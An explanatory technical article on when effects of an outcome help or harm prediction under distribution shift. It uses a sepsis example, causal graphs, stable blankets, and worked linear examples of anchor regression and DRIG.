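# When Effects of the Outcome Help or Harm Prediction in New Environments

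## What does it mean to predict an outcome from its effects?

A statistical predictor estimates one variable, the outcome, from other variables, called features. Some features are causes of the outcome and some are effects of it. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever is reasoning from an effect. Much of diagnosis works this way, because an effect often carries more information about the outcome than any known cause does. But a predictor that was accurate on the data used to fit it can fail in another hospital, country or year, because the process by which the outcome produces its effects may be different. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers study this problem under the names distribution shift and domain generalization. Some of them use causal models, which represent each process behind the data separately.

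Suppose we want to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that is more likely in patients with weakened immune systems. Sepsis disturbs blood clotting, which laboratories measure as the international normalized ratio (INR), and it prompts doctors to order a blood culture. A predictor could use the patient's immune status, the INR and whether a doctor ordered a culture. The INR and the order are both effects of the outcome. The INR depends on body chemistry, which is much the same everywhere, whereas the order depends on the local protocol and on how strongly doctors tend to suspect sepsis before they request a culture.

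Such habits leave strong traces in medical records. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, the presence of an order alone was significantly associated with the patient's odds of survival. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing of the orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did. Part of the reason is that sick people generate more data. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who received anaesthetic services and counted about five times as many days with laboratory results for the severely ill as for the healthy.

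Predictive models use these traces. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens said she suspected that the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial warning system, relies partly on data that encode clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that models of acute kidney injury relied substantially on the pattern of laboratory orders. A preliminary model without the time stamps predicted equally well on data like the training data, so the reliance was avoidable in that case.

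Doctors' test-ordering habits also differ between hospitals. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, compared two hospitals in one network with similar patients and a similar prevalence of sepsis. Doctors ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at the second. A conventional sepsis model from the first hospital was slightly less accurate at the second.

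Data on an outcome's biological effects can change between environments, just as data on human decisions can. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, describe two imaginary hospitals whose monitoring equipment gives different readings for the same patient. They also consider weight loss as a sign of lung cancer. If a health service widens its screening, doctors find some cancers earlier, in patients who are less ill, and the average weight loss among diagnosed patients changes. To judge whether an effect is stable, one has to consider the whole process between the outcome and the recorded value, including measurement.

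Effects also can't be used to predict an illness that will start next year, because they do not exist yet. Butler and colleagues call prediction from effects the "anti-causal" direction and note that it suits diagnosis but not prognosis.

### Causal models and environments

The formal tool is the structural causal model. In the version that Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, use, it consists of one equation per variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. With two further variables, a blood-thinning drug and the charge for the culture on the patient's bill, the equations for the example are:

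- immune status := noise
- blood thinner := noise
- sepsis := f₁(immune status, noise)
- INR := f₂(sepsis, blood thinner, noise)
- culture order := f₃(sepsis, noise)
- charge := f₄(culture order, noise)

Each equation is the mechanism of the variable on its left, which can also be described as the conditional distribution of that variable given its direct causes. The causal graph has a node for every variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and it must contain no cycles. A variable's parents are its direct causes, its children are its direct effects, and its descendants are all its effects, direct or indirect. For sepsis, immune status is the parent, INR and culture order are children, and the charge is a descendant but not a child.

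The blood thinner is the other parent of a child, because it raises the INR but, in this simplified model, does not affect who develops sepsis. Real graphs are more complicated. *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018) presents one, developed with a medical expert, in which seven conditions, such as chronic liver disease, both affect the INR and raise the risk of sepsis.

An environment is a setting with its own distribution of the variables. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, gives as examples ten countries, or successive blocks of time in economic data. In a structural causal model, a change of environment replaces some equations and leaves the rest unchanged. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, represent this with an extra node E that has no parents and has an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may change.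 In the example, E has an arrow into culture order because ordering habits vary, and another into immune status because one hospital may have a large cancer ward and the other none.

The substantive assumptions come from the missing arrows. An arrow from E to a variable only allows that variable's mechanism to change between environments. By omitting the arrow from E to INR, the analyst assumes that clotting responds to sepsis in the same way everywhere, and that laboratories measure clotting in the same way too.

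### Blocked and open paths

Whether a feature is safe to use depends on whether information can still pass between E and the outcome once the predictor has taken the feature into account. We can read this off a graph using d-separation, a rule for checking whether a given set of variables blocks each path between two others. A path can follow arrows in either direction. Three patterns of arrows determine whether it is blocked.

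In a chain such as E → immune status → sepsis, the first and last variables are associated until we condition on the middle one, which means comparing only cases where it has the same value. Sepsis is more common in the hospital with the cancer ward, but the difference disappears among patients with the same immune status.

A fork has a common cause in the middle, as in INR ← sepsis → culture order. Patients with abnormal clotting, as measured by INR, have more culture orders because sepsis causes both. Like a chain, a fork is open by default, so its two ends are associated unless we condition on the middle variable, here sepsis.

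Conditioning has the opposite effect on a collider, a variable at which two arrows meet. The path E → culture order ← sepsis is blocked when we condition on nothing, and conditioning on the order opens it. Suppose 2.1% of patients at both hospitals have sepsis, the prevalence in the data of Subbaswamy and colleagues, and doctors at both order the test for 90% of those patients. If the overall order rates are 11% and 23%, about 17% of the patients with an order have sepsis at the first hospital, but only about 8% at the second. Knowing the hospital therefore helps predict sepsis among patients with an order. Conditioning on a descendant of the collider, here the charge on the bill, also opens the path.

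A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given S.

### The best predictor when nothing changes

Consider a single hospital, so that E plays no part. Write Y for the outcome, X for all the features and f for a predictor. The risk of f is its expected loss. With squared loss, which also works for a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, the risk splits into two terms:

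𝔼[(Y − f(X))²] = 𝔼[Var(Y | X)] + 𝔼[(𝔼[Y | X] − f(X))²]

The first term does not depend on f. The second is zero when f(X) equals 𝔼[Y | X], so the best predictor is the conditional mean of the outcome given the features. For sepsis, this is the probability of sepsis given everything in the record.

The Markov blanket of the outcome is the smallest set of features that blocks every path between the outcome and all remaining features. It consists of the outcome's parents, its children and the children's other parents. In the example, these are immune status, INR, culture order and blood thinner. The charge is excluded because it depends on sepsis only through the culture order. Given the blanket, the outcome is independent of the other features, so its conditional mean given the blanket equals its conditional mean given all the features. A predictor that uses only the blanket can therefore attain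 the lowest possible risk. Kühne and colleagues state the result for a wider class of losses that includes the log loss common in classification.

A blood thinner helps to predict sepsis even though it neither causes sepsis nor results from it. Both sepsis and the drug affect the INR, which makes the INR a collider (sepsis → INR ← blood thinner). On its own, the drug is no evidence about sepsis. Once the INR is known to be high, however, sepsis is more likely if the patient has no prescription for a blood thinner, because the drug could have explained the high INR without sepsis.

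### Invariant sets and why the parents form one

The Markov blanket contains the culture order, and we saw in the arithmetic above that the order's relation to the outcome changes when the hospital changes. We want a set of features whose relation to the outcome stays the same. Kühne and colleagues call a set S invariant if the outcome is independent of E given the features in S or, equivalently, if the distribution of the outcome given those features is the same in every environment under consideration. Pfister and colleagues require only that the conditional mean be the same, which is equivalent for a yes-or-no outcome.

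| Features in the set | Invariant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | E → immune status → sepsis is open |
| Immune status | Yes | Every path from E is blocked |
| Immune status, INR, blood thinner | Yes | Every path from E is blocked |
| Immune status, culture order | No | The order is a collider between E and sepsis |
| Immune status, charge | No | The charge is a descendant of that collider |

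Invariant sets can thus include effects of the outcome. Pfister and colleagues named the set with INR and blood thinner the stable blanket. The simplest invariant set contains only the outcome's parents, an idea Bühlmann traces to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. This set is invariant because, given the parents' values, the outcome is a fixed function of those values and its own noise, and neither the function nor the noise distribution varies with the environment.

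The graph leads to the same conclusion. Conditioning on the outcome's parents blocks any path from E that enters the outcome through a parent. A path that reaches the outcome through a child has an arrow out of E at one end and an arrow out of the outcome at the other, so it must contain a collider among the outcome's descendants. In a graph without cycles, no parent of the outcome can also be its descendant, so conditioning on the parents does not open the path at that collider.

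Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, prove the linear version and allow environments to change any number of the other variables. The argument needs two assumptions:

- The outcome's own mechanism is the same in every environment: there is no arrow from E to the outcome.
- No hidden common cause influences both the outcome and its parents.

The change in the clinical criteria for sepsis from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3 clearly violates the assumption about the mechanism. Butler and colleagues note that the emphasis moved from signs of inflammation to signs of organ dysfunction, and a different group of patients received the label. Choosing different features cannot make the old and new labels agree.

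Hidden common causes break invariance through a collider. Suppose general frailty, which nobody records, weakens the immune system and also raises the risk of sepsis by other routes. Conditioning on immune status then opens the path E → immune status ← frailty → sepsis. In a hospital where most weak immune systems are due to chemotherapy, a weak immune system is a poorer sign of frailty than elsewhere, so the rate of sepsis among such patients differs too. Bühlmann regards this kind of hidden confounding as perhaps the most prominent way invariance fails. The assumption that there are no hidden common causes is also harder to check than the assumption that nothing intervened on the outcome. Peters and colleagues think one can often verify the second in practice, but a hidden cause is missing from the data.

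They add that the set of direct causes has to be complete. The outcome's relationship to indirect causes, or to only some of the direct causes, may not be invariant. If catheters also cause sepsis and the second hospital uses more of them, immune status alone is no longer enough.

### Risk in environments without data

A predictor's error can vary across environments even when it uses an invariant set. Suppose that in every hospital, sepsis occurs in 10% of patients with a weak immune system and 1% of the others. A predictor that outputs these two probabilities is correct everywhere, but its risk under squared loss is about 0.018 where a tenth of the patients have a weak immune system and about 0.050 where half of them do, because sepsis is less predictable in patients with a weak immune system. The risk of predicting from the parents is constant only in special cases. Kühne and colleagues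 give one in which the outcome equals a function of its parents plus independent noise with mean zero, so the risk is the variance of the noise in every environment.

To compare predictors over many environments, researchers often use the worst-case risk. If Rₑ(f) is the risk of predictor f in environment e, the worst-case risk is the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of Rₑ(f) over all environments under consideration. This value depends on which environments are included. Subbaswamy and colleagues search the existing data for the subpopulation of a given size with the highest average loss, while holding the distribution of demographics and disease status fixed. This covers changes in how often doctors order a test, but it cannot cover events that never occur in the data, and they warn against judging a model for intensive care from emergency-department records. Bühlmann considers a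 much larger class of environments, which allows changes of any strength in the features as long as the outcome's mechanism stays the same.

An analyst predicting in an unseen environment has no data from the new hospital and must fix the predictor beforehand. Adaptation is a different task, because the analyst already has some data from the new environment. Even if those records lack confirmed diagnoses, the analyst can use them to reweight the old patients so that they resemble the new ones, or to look for separating sets, which block every path between the outcome and the variable marking the new environment. If the records include diagnoses, the analyst can re-estimate how an order relates to sepsis at that hospital. Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend adaptation wherever possible, but Butler and colleagues point out that privacy law may prevent it and that a clinic may lack the computing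 power and time to retrain a model. A hospital that installs a finished model and never updates it counts as an unseen environment.

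## How can the same effect reduce the error in one environment and raise it without limit in another?

In the sepsis example, the culture order belongs to the Markov blanket but to no invariant set. Including it helps at the hospital that supplied the training data and may hurt elsewhere, but the graph alone cannot tell us by how much. We can calculate the amounts in a linear model with three variables:

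- X₁ := N₁
- Y := X₁ + N_Y
- X₂ := Y + I + N₂

Y is the outcome, X₁ is its parent and X₂ is its child. The noise terms N₁, N_Y and N₂ are independent and standard normal. The shift I is constant within an environment but differs between environments, so X₂ is a shifting child. For example, Y could be the severity of an illness, X₁ the patient's exposure to its cause, and X₂ the reading of a monitor whose calibration is off by I. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2021) discusses a model with the same structure, but with arbitrary functions in place of the linear ones.

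Take a predictor aX₁ + bX₂. If we substitute the equations, its error is:

Y − aX₁ − bX₂ = (1 − a − b)X₁ + (1 − b)N_Y − bN₂ − bI

Whatever b is, the best choice of a is 1 − b, because it removes X₁ from the error. The mean squared error is then:

MSE = (1 − b)² + b² + b²I²

The term (1 − b)² comes from the outcome's own noise, b² from the noise in the effect, and b²I² from the shift. A predictor that uses only the parent has b = 0, so its error is 1 in every environment.

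Suppose an analyst fits least squares to data from an environment where I = 0. Minimising (1 − b)² + b² gives b = 1/2, so the fitted predictor is the average of X₁ and X₂, because each differs from Y by one unit of independent noise. In an environment with shift I, the predictor's error is 1/2 + I²/4, so using the effect halves the error when I = 0. The benefit disappears at I² = 2, and at I = 10 the error is 25.5.

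Nothing in the training data indicates this. Cross-validation on those data measures the error only at I = 0, where averaging is clearly better. The effect, X₂, even looks more useful than X₁ at I = 0, because the best predictor from X₂ alone has an error of 2/3, compared with 1 for X₁ alone.

A shift harms prediction only when it differs between the training environment and the new one. If the monitor at the training hospital always reads 10 too high, least squares with an intercept subtracts 5 from every prediction, and the error is 0.5 again. The same predictor would have an error of 25.5 at a hospital with a correctly calibrated monitor.

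### Training on several environments

Data from several hospitals reduce the problem. Suppose the shifts in the training environments average zero and have variance V, and the analyst pools all the data. Least squares now minimises (1 − b)² + b² + b²V, which gives:

b = 1/(2 + V)

The more the monitors disagree, the less weight X₂ receives. At V = 8, the weight is 0.1, and the error in an environment with shift I is 0.82 + 0.01I².

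| Shift I | Parent only (b = 0) | Trained at I = 0 (b = 0.5) | Trained with V = 8 (b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1 | 6.75 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1 | 25.50 | 1.82 |

The weight never reaches zero, however large V is. The pooled predictor is better than the parent as long as I² is below 2(1 + V), which is 18 here. Its error also grows without limit as I² increases past that threshold. More varied training data raise the threshold but do not remove it.

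Kühne and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with five features, in which a neural network changed two of them, within a bound, to make the predictions worse. In the linear version, the error of the predictor based on the parents and that of the predictor based on the stable blanket stayed constant as the bound increased. A predictor that used all five features did well under weak interventions, but its error rose sharply under strong ones.

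### A change in the slope

So far the effect has always risen one for one with the outcome. The relation itself can also change. Suppose another hospital records X₂ on a scale where high numbers mean good health, so that X₂ := −Y + N₂. The slope of X₂ on Y has gone from 1 to −1, with no shift at all. The error of the half-and-half predictor is now X₁ + 1.5N_Y − 0.5N₂, and its mean square rises from 0.5 to 3.5. For a general slope c, it is:

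MSE = [(1 − c)² + (2 − c)² + 1]/4

At c = 0, where the effect no longer responds to the outcome, the error is 1.5. That is already worse than ignoring X₂.

At c = −1, however, X₂ contains as much information about the outcome as it did before. Someone who knew the scale was reversed could predict with (X₁ − X₂)/2 and have an error of 0.5. Likewise, someone who knew the monitor's offset I could subtract it. The loss comes from applying one environment's relation in another.

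Pooling training data with different slopes can make least squares give X₂ a weight of exactly zero, which differences in offset alone never do. This happens when half of the data have slope 1 and half have slope −1, because the associations cancel.

### The worst case over unlimited shifts

If the value of I is unbounded, the term b²I² makes the worst-case risk infinite for every predictor with b ≠ 0. The linear predictor with the lowest worst-case risk therefore uses only X₁, with coefficient 1, as in the outcome's own equation.

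Bühlmann states that, for linear models in general, the causal coefficients have the smallest worst-case squared error over environments in which the features can change by any amount but the outcome's mechanism stays fixed. These are the coefficients in the outcome's structural equation, so they are zero for every feature that is not a parent of the outcome, including all of its effects.

Christiansen and colleagues allow hidden common causes and give a precise condition on how strong the changes must be. In their model Y = f(X) + ξ, where f is the causal function and ξ combines noise with the influence of hidden variables. Environments can change how the features arise but not f or the distribution of ξ. They prove that f is the unique linear predictor with the smallest worst-case risk if the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix 𝔼[XXᵀ] has no upper bound over the environments. This eigenvalue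 is the smallest mean square of any weighted combination of the features whose squared weights sum to 1. The condition therefore requires environments in which the features vary enormously in every direction at once.

To see why this is enough, take a linear predictor whose coefficients differ from the causal ones by a vector d. Its risk is:

𝔼[(dᵀX)²] + 𝔼[ξ²] + 2𝔼[ξ dᵀX]

The causal function has d = 0, so its risk is 𝔼[ξ²] in every environment. For any other d, the condition makes 𝔼[(dᵀX)²] grow without limit. The term 2𝔼[ξ dᵀX] may be negative, but its size grows no faster than the square root of 𝔼[(dᵀX)²], so the risk still grows without limit.

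A model of the form Y = f(X) + ξ also covers effects of the outcome, because such a system can be rewritten in this form, as Christiansen and colleagues show. In the example, substituting X₁ + N_Y for Y in the last equation gives X₂ := X₁ + N_Y + I + N₂. The data are the same, but X₂ is now a feature that shares a hidden cause, N_Y, with the outcome. Everything that X₂ adds to the prediction comes from this shared noise.

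The eigenvalue condition does not hold in the three-variable example, because only X₂ shifts and the mean square of X₁ stays at 1. We obtained the causal coefficient there only because X₁ is independent of N_Y. Suppose a hidden variable gives X₁ and N_Y a covariance of 0.5. If only X₂ can shift, the best worst-case predictor is 1.5X₁, with an error of 0.75, compared with 1 for the causal coefficient. If X₁ can also shift by any amount, the error of 1.5X₁ can grow without limit, and the causal coefficient is best again.

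There is another route to the same conclusion which needs neither linear predictors nor large shifts. Suppose that in one possible environment the monitor is broken and X₂ is pure noise. No predictor can have an error below 1 there, because nothing in the data carries information about N_Y. The parent has an error of 1 everywhere, so no predictor has a smaller worst-case risk. Christiansen and colleagues prove this whenever at least one environment makes the features independent of the hidden variables. The harm can be quite modest in such a case. If the broken monitor's noise has variance 3, like the readings in an environment without a shift, the half-and-half predictor has an error of 2. (In this example X₁ is also the whole stable blanket, which Kühne and colleagues prove to be worst-case optimal under certain conditions.)

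All of these results assume that the outcome's mechanism stays fixed, and the conclusion can reverse if it changes. Suppose a new strain of the illness adds J to every patient's severity, so that Y := X₁ + J + N_Y, while the monitors are accurate. The parent's error is now 1 + J², and the half-and-half predictor's is 1/2 + J²/4. A predictor that reports X₂ unchanged has an error of 1 for every J, since the monitor registers the extra severity. The effect is therefore a more robust feature than the parent when the outcome's own mechanism can change without limit.

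*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) presents a related case in which a hidden common cause of the feature and the outcome shifts. Predicting with the true causal coefficient gave larger errors than ordinary least squares for shifts of every size. Causal coefficients protect against changes in the features, so an analyst who expects other changes has no reason to prefer them.

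### What "without limit" requires

The error of 25.5 at I = 10 depends on the loss as well as on the shift. An error can grow without limit only if the environments allow arbitrarily large changes, the loss has no upper bound, and the predictor keeps responding as the effect becomes more extreme.

If calibration checks guarantee that no monitor is off by more than 2, the half-and-half predictor's error cannot exceed 1.5. The analyst can also write the predictor as X₁ + (X₂ − X₁)/2 and cap the correction, (X₂ − X₁)/2, at 1 in either direction. This raises the error at I = 0 only from 0.50 to about 0.53, and the error stays below 2 however large the shift is. The parent still has a better worst case than the capped predictor, but the capped predictor's worst case is far better than the uncapped one's.

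Classification accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the harm is always finite. Suppose we only want to know whether Y is positive, and we predict that it is whenever the linear predictor is positive. Predictions from the parent are then correct 75% of the time. The half-and-half predictor is correct 83% of the time without a shift, but at I = 10 it classifies almost every case as positive and is correct only half the time. With the reversed slope, it is correct 33% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

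Colored MNIST, a well-known image task introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), has this structure. A classifier has to tell whether a red or green handwritten digit is in the range 0–4 or 5–9. As *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) describes the construction, one first flips the correct label with a fixed probability, then sets the colour according to the resulting label, and finally flips the colour with a probability that depends on the environment. Colour is thus an effect of the label, and the mechanism that produces it changes between environments.

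In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the best possible classifier that ignores colour has an accuracy of 75% in both the training and test environments. A classifier that uses only colour is more accurate wherever fewer than a quarter of the colours are flipped. It is right for 90% of the images if a tenth of the colours are flipped, but for only 10% if nine tenths are flipped.

A medical model usually outputs a probability, so how harmful a shift appears depends on the score used to evaluate the model. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the 0-or-1 outcome, so it is at most 1. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, and it has no maximum. If the model gave a probability of 0.001 to sepsis in a patient who has it, the log loss is about 6.9. In a logistic regression, the log-odds move in proportion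 to the shift, so a large enough shift can make the model almost certain of the wrong answer. Its log loss can grow without limit, although its accuracy cannot fall below zero.

### Shifts of limited size

A monitor's error is always finite. Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that real perturbations are seldom arbitrarily large, and that full protection against arbitrarily large ones reduces accuracy on data that have changed little or not at all. We can calculate this loss of accuracy in the example.

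Suppose we know that I² is at most B. The worst-case error of a predictor with weight b on X₂ is (1 − b)² + b² + b²B. This is the expression that pooled least squares minimises, with B in place of V, so the best weight is 1/(2 + B). The worst-case error with this weight is:

(1 + B)/(2 + B)

| Largest I² planned for (B) | Weight on X₂ | Worst-case error | Error if I = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
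| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

If the shift is limited, so that B is finite, the best linear predictor gives the shifting child some weight. With weight b, the worst-case error is 1 − 2b + b²(2 + B). The term that lowers the error is proportional to b and the term that raises it is proportional to b², so a small enough weight always brings the error below 1. When B is large, however, the improvement is tiny. At B = 98 it is 1% in the worst case and 2% without a shift, and an analyst with a finite sample might reasonably give it up.

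Even where the causal function is not the best choice, a better predictor cannot differ from it by much. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if a predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal function's, the mean squared difference between the two functions' predictions is at most four times the variance of ξ in every environment considered. In the example, this limit is 4.

### Anchor regression and its extension

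An analyst rarely knows B and usually has many features, some of which shift together. Anchor regression, a method from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, uses the training data to estimate which shifts to expect. The analyst then chooses how much larger than these the future shifts might be. The anchor is a variable that no other variable in the system influences, such as the hospital or the year of the record.

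When the anchor is a label for the environment, the method splits each prediction error into its average in that environment and the deviation from this average. It then chooses the coefficients that minimise:

mean squared deviation + γ × mean squared environment average

Anchor regression with γ = 1 is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises predictors whose errors differ systematically between environments. In our example, the average error in an environment is −bI, so anchor regression minimises (1 − b)² + b² + γb²V, which gives X₂ the weight b = 1/(2 + γV).

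Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for any coefficients, this penalised error equals the largest mean squared error over a specific set of shifts. In the example, the set is all shifts with I² ≤ γV, so choosing γ amounts to choosing B = γV. With V = 8 and γ = 5, the weight is 1/42 and the error is at most 0.98 for every I² up to 40. Ordinary least squares corresponds to B = V, so it protects only against shifts up to the typical size in the training data.

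The theorem holds for linear models with hidden variables and allows the environment to act on the outcome or on the hidden variables, but it covers only shifts in directions that occurred in training. If all the training monitors had the same calibration, V is zero and the weight on X₂ stays at one half for every γ.

The same trade-off appears when the problem is a hidden common cause instead of an effect of the outcome. In one of Rothenhäusler and colleagues' examples, a hidden variable H affects both the feature X and the outcome Y, with Y := X + 2H + noise. When X shifts by 1.8, their equations imply a mean squared error of 5.0 for the causal coefficient, 4.7 for least squares and 4.3 for anchor regression with γ = 5. The causal coefficient has the same error however far X shifts, and that error is lower than anchor regression's for shifts above about 3.5. *Causality and Generalizability*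 (Jakobsen, 2021) shows that K-class estimators, a family from econometrics, also protect against interventions of limited size.

The penalty in anchor regression depends only on differences in averages between environments. Suppose one hospital's monitor is perfectly calibrated, while another's has an offset that varies from patient to patient with mean zero and variance 8. The average prediction error is the same at both hospitals, so the penalty is zero for every γ. With equal amounts of data from each hospital, anchor regression gives X₂ the same weight as pooled least squares, 1/6, and protects against I² up to 4.

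*Causality-oriented robustness* (Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb, 2023) extends the method to such cases. Its estimator, distributional robustness via invariant gradients (DRIG), takes the error in the environment where it is smallest and adds γ times the average amount by which the errors in all the environments exceed it. DRIG therefore takes account of differences in variance as well as in averages. For the two hospitals with γ = 5, the weight on X₂ falls to 1/22 and the protection covers values of I² up to 20.

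The general guarantee concerns the second moments of the noise, meaning the averages of its squares and cross-products. Let S⁰ be the matrix of second moments in a reference environment, Sᵉ the matrix in environment e, and ωᵉ weights that sum to 1. DRIG has the smallest worst-case squared error of all linear predictors over every new environment whose noise v satisfies:

𝔼[vvᵀ] ≼ S⁰ + γ Σₑ ωᵉ(Sᵉ − S⁰)

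The sign ≼ means that the right side minus the left side has no negative eigenvalue. Besides linearity, Shen and colleagues assume that the reference environment has the smallest noise in this sense, although they also give a weaker condition. DRIG and anchor regression coincide if the environments differ only in their averages and the shift is zero in the reference environment.

Shen and colleagues compared the methods in small examples with one feature, two training environments and γ = 5. When only the feature shifted, DRIG had a lower error than the causal coefficient for small and moderate shifts, and a lower error than least squares for fairly strong ones. When the environment also acted on the outcome, the causal coefficient's error also grew with the strength of the shift, and DRIG clearly outperformed all the other methods. They also considered group distributionally robust optimisation,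 which minimises the error in the worst training environment. It has no parameter like γ, so it cannot protect against shifts larger than those in training.

Choosing γ still requires a judgement about the future. Bühlmann suggests either deciding in advance how much protection one wants or holding out whole environments and checking the worst error on them. If the variables are jointly normal, γ also corresponds to a quantile, and setting it to 3.84 minimises the 95th percentile of the expected squared error across environments like those in training.

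Christiansen and colleagues show that if the real shifts stay within the set the analyst planned for, the resulting predictor's worst-case risk is no higher than the causal function's. Outside that set, it can be higher. In our example, a predictor built for I² up to 8 remains better than the parent until I² reaches 18. At I = 10, its error is 1.82, compared with 1 for the parent. Planning for shifts that never occur can raise the error by at most 0.5, from 0.5 to the parent's 1, but planning for shifts that are too small can raise it without limit.

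## Which effects of the outcome are safe to include?

Anchor regression and DRIG reduce the weight on a shifting child, but the analyst has to guess how large future shifts will be. An effect whose own mechanism is the same everywhere requires no such guess. An analyst who knows the causal graph can find these effects, and the features that must accompany them, in three steps:

1. Mark the shifting children, which are the children of the outcome that have an arrow from E.
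2. Strike them out, together with all their descendants.
3. Keep the outcome's parents, its remaining children, and the other parents of those children.

The result is the stable blanket. In the sepsis example, the culture order is the only shifting child, so we remove it and its descendant, the charge. We keep immune status (the parent), INR (the remaining child) and the blood thinner (INR's other parent).

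If D is the set of features struck in step 2, PA stands for parents and CH for children, the stable blanket is:

SB(Y) = PA(Y) ∪ (CH(Y) \ D) ∪ (PA(CH(Y) \ D) \ {Y})

Pfister and colleagues define it slightly differently, as the smallest set of unstruck features that makes the other unstruck features uninformative about the outcome. This is the outcome's Markov blanket after step 2. They prove that their definition is equivalent to the earlier one.

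Step 2 can remove features whose own mechanisms never change. The charge for a culture is one such feature, since the price could be the same at every hospital. Step 2 can also remove a direct child of the outcome. For example, the time until a patient receives antibiotics might depend on sepsis and on whether a doctor ordered a culture, in the same way at every hospital. We remove this time because it is a descendant of the culture order, so conditioning on it would open the path E → culture order ← sepsis.

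Conversely, step 2 does not remove every feature whose mechanism changes. Immune status varies between hospitals, but we keep it because it is a parent of sepsis. Other features pass step 2 but are dropped in step 3. For example, doctors might order a second clotting test when the first INR is high, with a threshold that differs between hospitals. The second order is a shifting descendant of sepsis but not a child of it, so step 2 does not remove it. Step 3 drops it because it adds no information about sepsis beyond the INR. This classification depends on which variables the database contains. If the hospital stored the second order but not the INR, the order would be a shifting child of sepsis in the graph of recorded variables.

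Kühne and colleagues illustrate the construction with five features. X₁ is a parent of the outcome, X₃ and X₄ are its children, and X₅ is downstream of X₄. The environment acts on X₁ and X₄. X₄ is the only child that shifts, so we remove X₄ and X₅, which leaves X₁, X₂ and X₃ as the stable blanket. X₂ qualifies through another arrow, since its arrow into X₄ would not be enough once X₄ is removed.

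### What a stable child adds

We can add a stable child to the linear example with the miscalibrated monitor:

- X₃ := Y + N₃

N₃ is again independent and standard normal. The stable blanket is now X₁ and X₃, and the best predictor from it is their average. Its error is (N_Y − N₃)/2, which has a mean square of 1/2 for every shift I. Averaging X₁ with the shifting child X₂ gave a mean squared error of 1/2 only when I = 0.

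Adding X₂ would still help in the training environment. Least squares fitted at I = 0 gives each of the three features a weight of 1/3, and the resulting error in an environment with shift I is 1/3 + I²/9.

| Features used | I = 0 | I = 1 | I = 2 | I = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ (parent) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₁, X₂ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 25.50 |
| X₁, X₃ (stable blanket) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
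| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 11.44 |

A stable child thus makes the shifting child less valuable. At I = 0, adding X₂ lowers the error by 0.5 without X₃ but by only 0.17 with X₃, and in the latter case the benefit disappears once I² exceeds 1.5. More stable children reduce the shifting child's value further. With k stable children, each equal to the outcome plus independent unit noise, the error is 1/(1 + k).

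Pfister and colleagues use the same example, but their printed equation for X₃ includes the shift I. This appears to be a misprint, because the shift would make X₃ as unstable as X₂, yet they conclude that X₃ generally helps in new environments and that the best invariant predictor gives it a non-zero weight.

Pooling varied training environments again reduces the weight on X₂. If the shifts have variance V, the weight is 1/(3 + 2V). At V = 8 this is 1/19, compared with 1/10 when X₃ was missing. Pfister and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear models, the pooled weight of every feature outside the stable blanket tends to zero as the variance of the shifts grows without limit. They assume that each source of shifts acts directly on only one variable and that its effects along different paths do not cancel.

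### Why a child's other parents matter

A stable child can be unsafe to use on its own. The blood thinner raises the INR, so the average INR is higher at a hospital with a large cardiology ward, where many patients take the drug. Neither body chemistry nor the laboratory has changed, but a predictor that uses only the INR will overestimate the risk of sepsis there.

To see the size of the problem, take an outcome without parents and a stable child X that has another parent C:

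- X := Y + C + N

In the training environment, Y, C and N are independent and standard normal. In a new environment, the mean of C is m. The best predictor from X alone in training is X/3, and its error in the new environment is:

𝔼[(Y − X/3)²] = 2/3 + m²/9

Ignoring X gives an error of 1, so using X alone is harmful once m² exceeds 3. An analyst who also has C can subtract it from X to get Y + N. The best predictor is then (X − C)/2, and its error is 1/2 for every m.

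Like the blood thinner, C does not help predict the outcome by itself. A procedure that ranks features by their individual correlation with the outcome would discard C, and X would then no longer be safe to include. In the graph, conditioning on X opens the path E → C → X ← Y, and conditioning on C blocks it.

An analyst who has no data on C has to treat X as a shifting child. Leaving C out of the graph turns the path E → C → X into a direct arrow E → X, even though the physical process that produces X is the same in every environment.

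By contrast, the other parents of a shifting child may help prediction only when we also use that child. For example, if staffing levels affect only how often doctors order cultures, they don't help predict sepsis once we remove the order. Keeping them would do no harm, but step 3 leaves them out.

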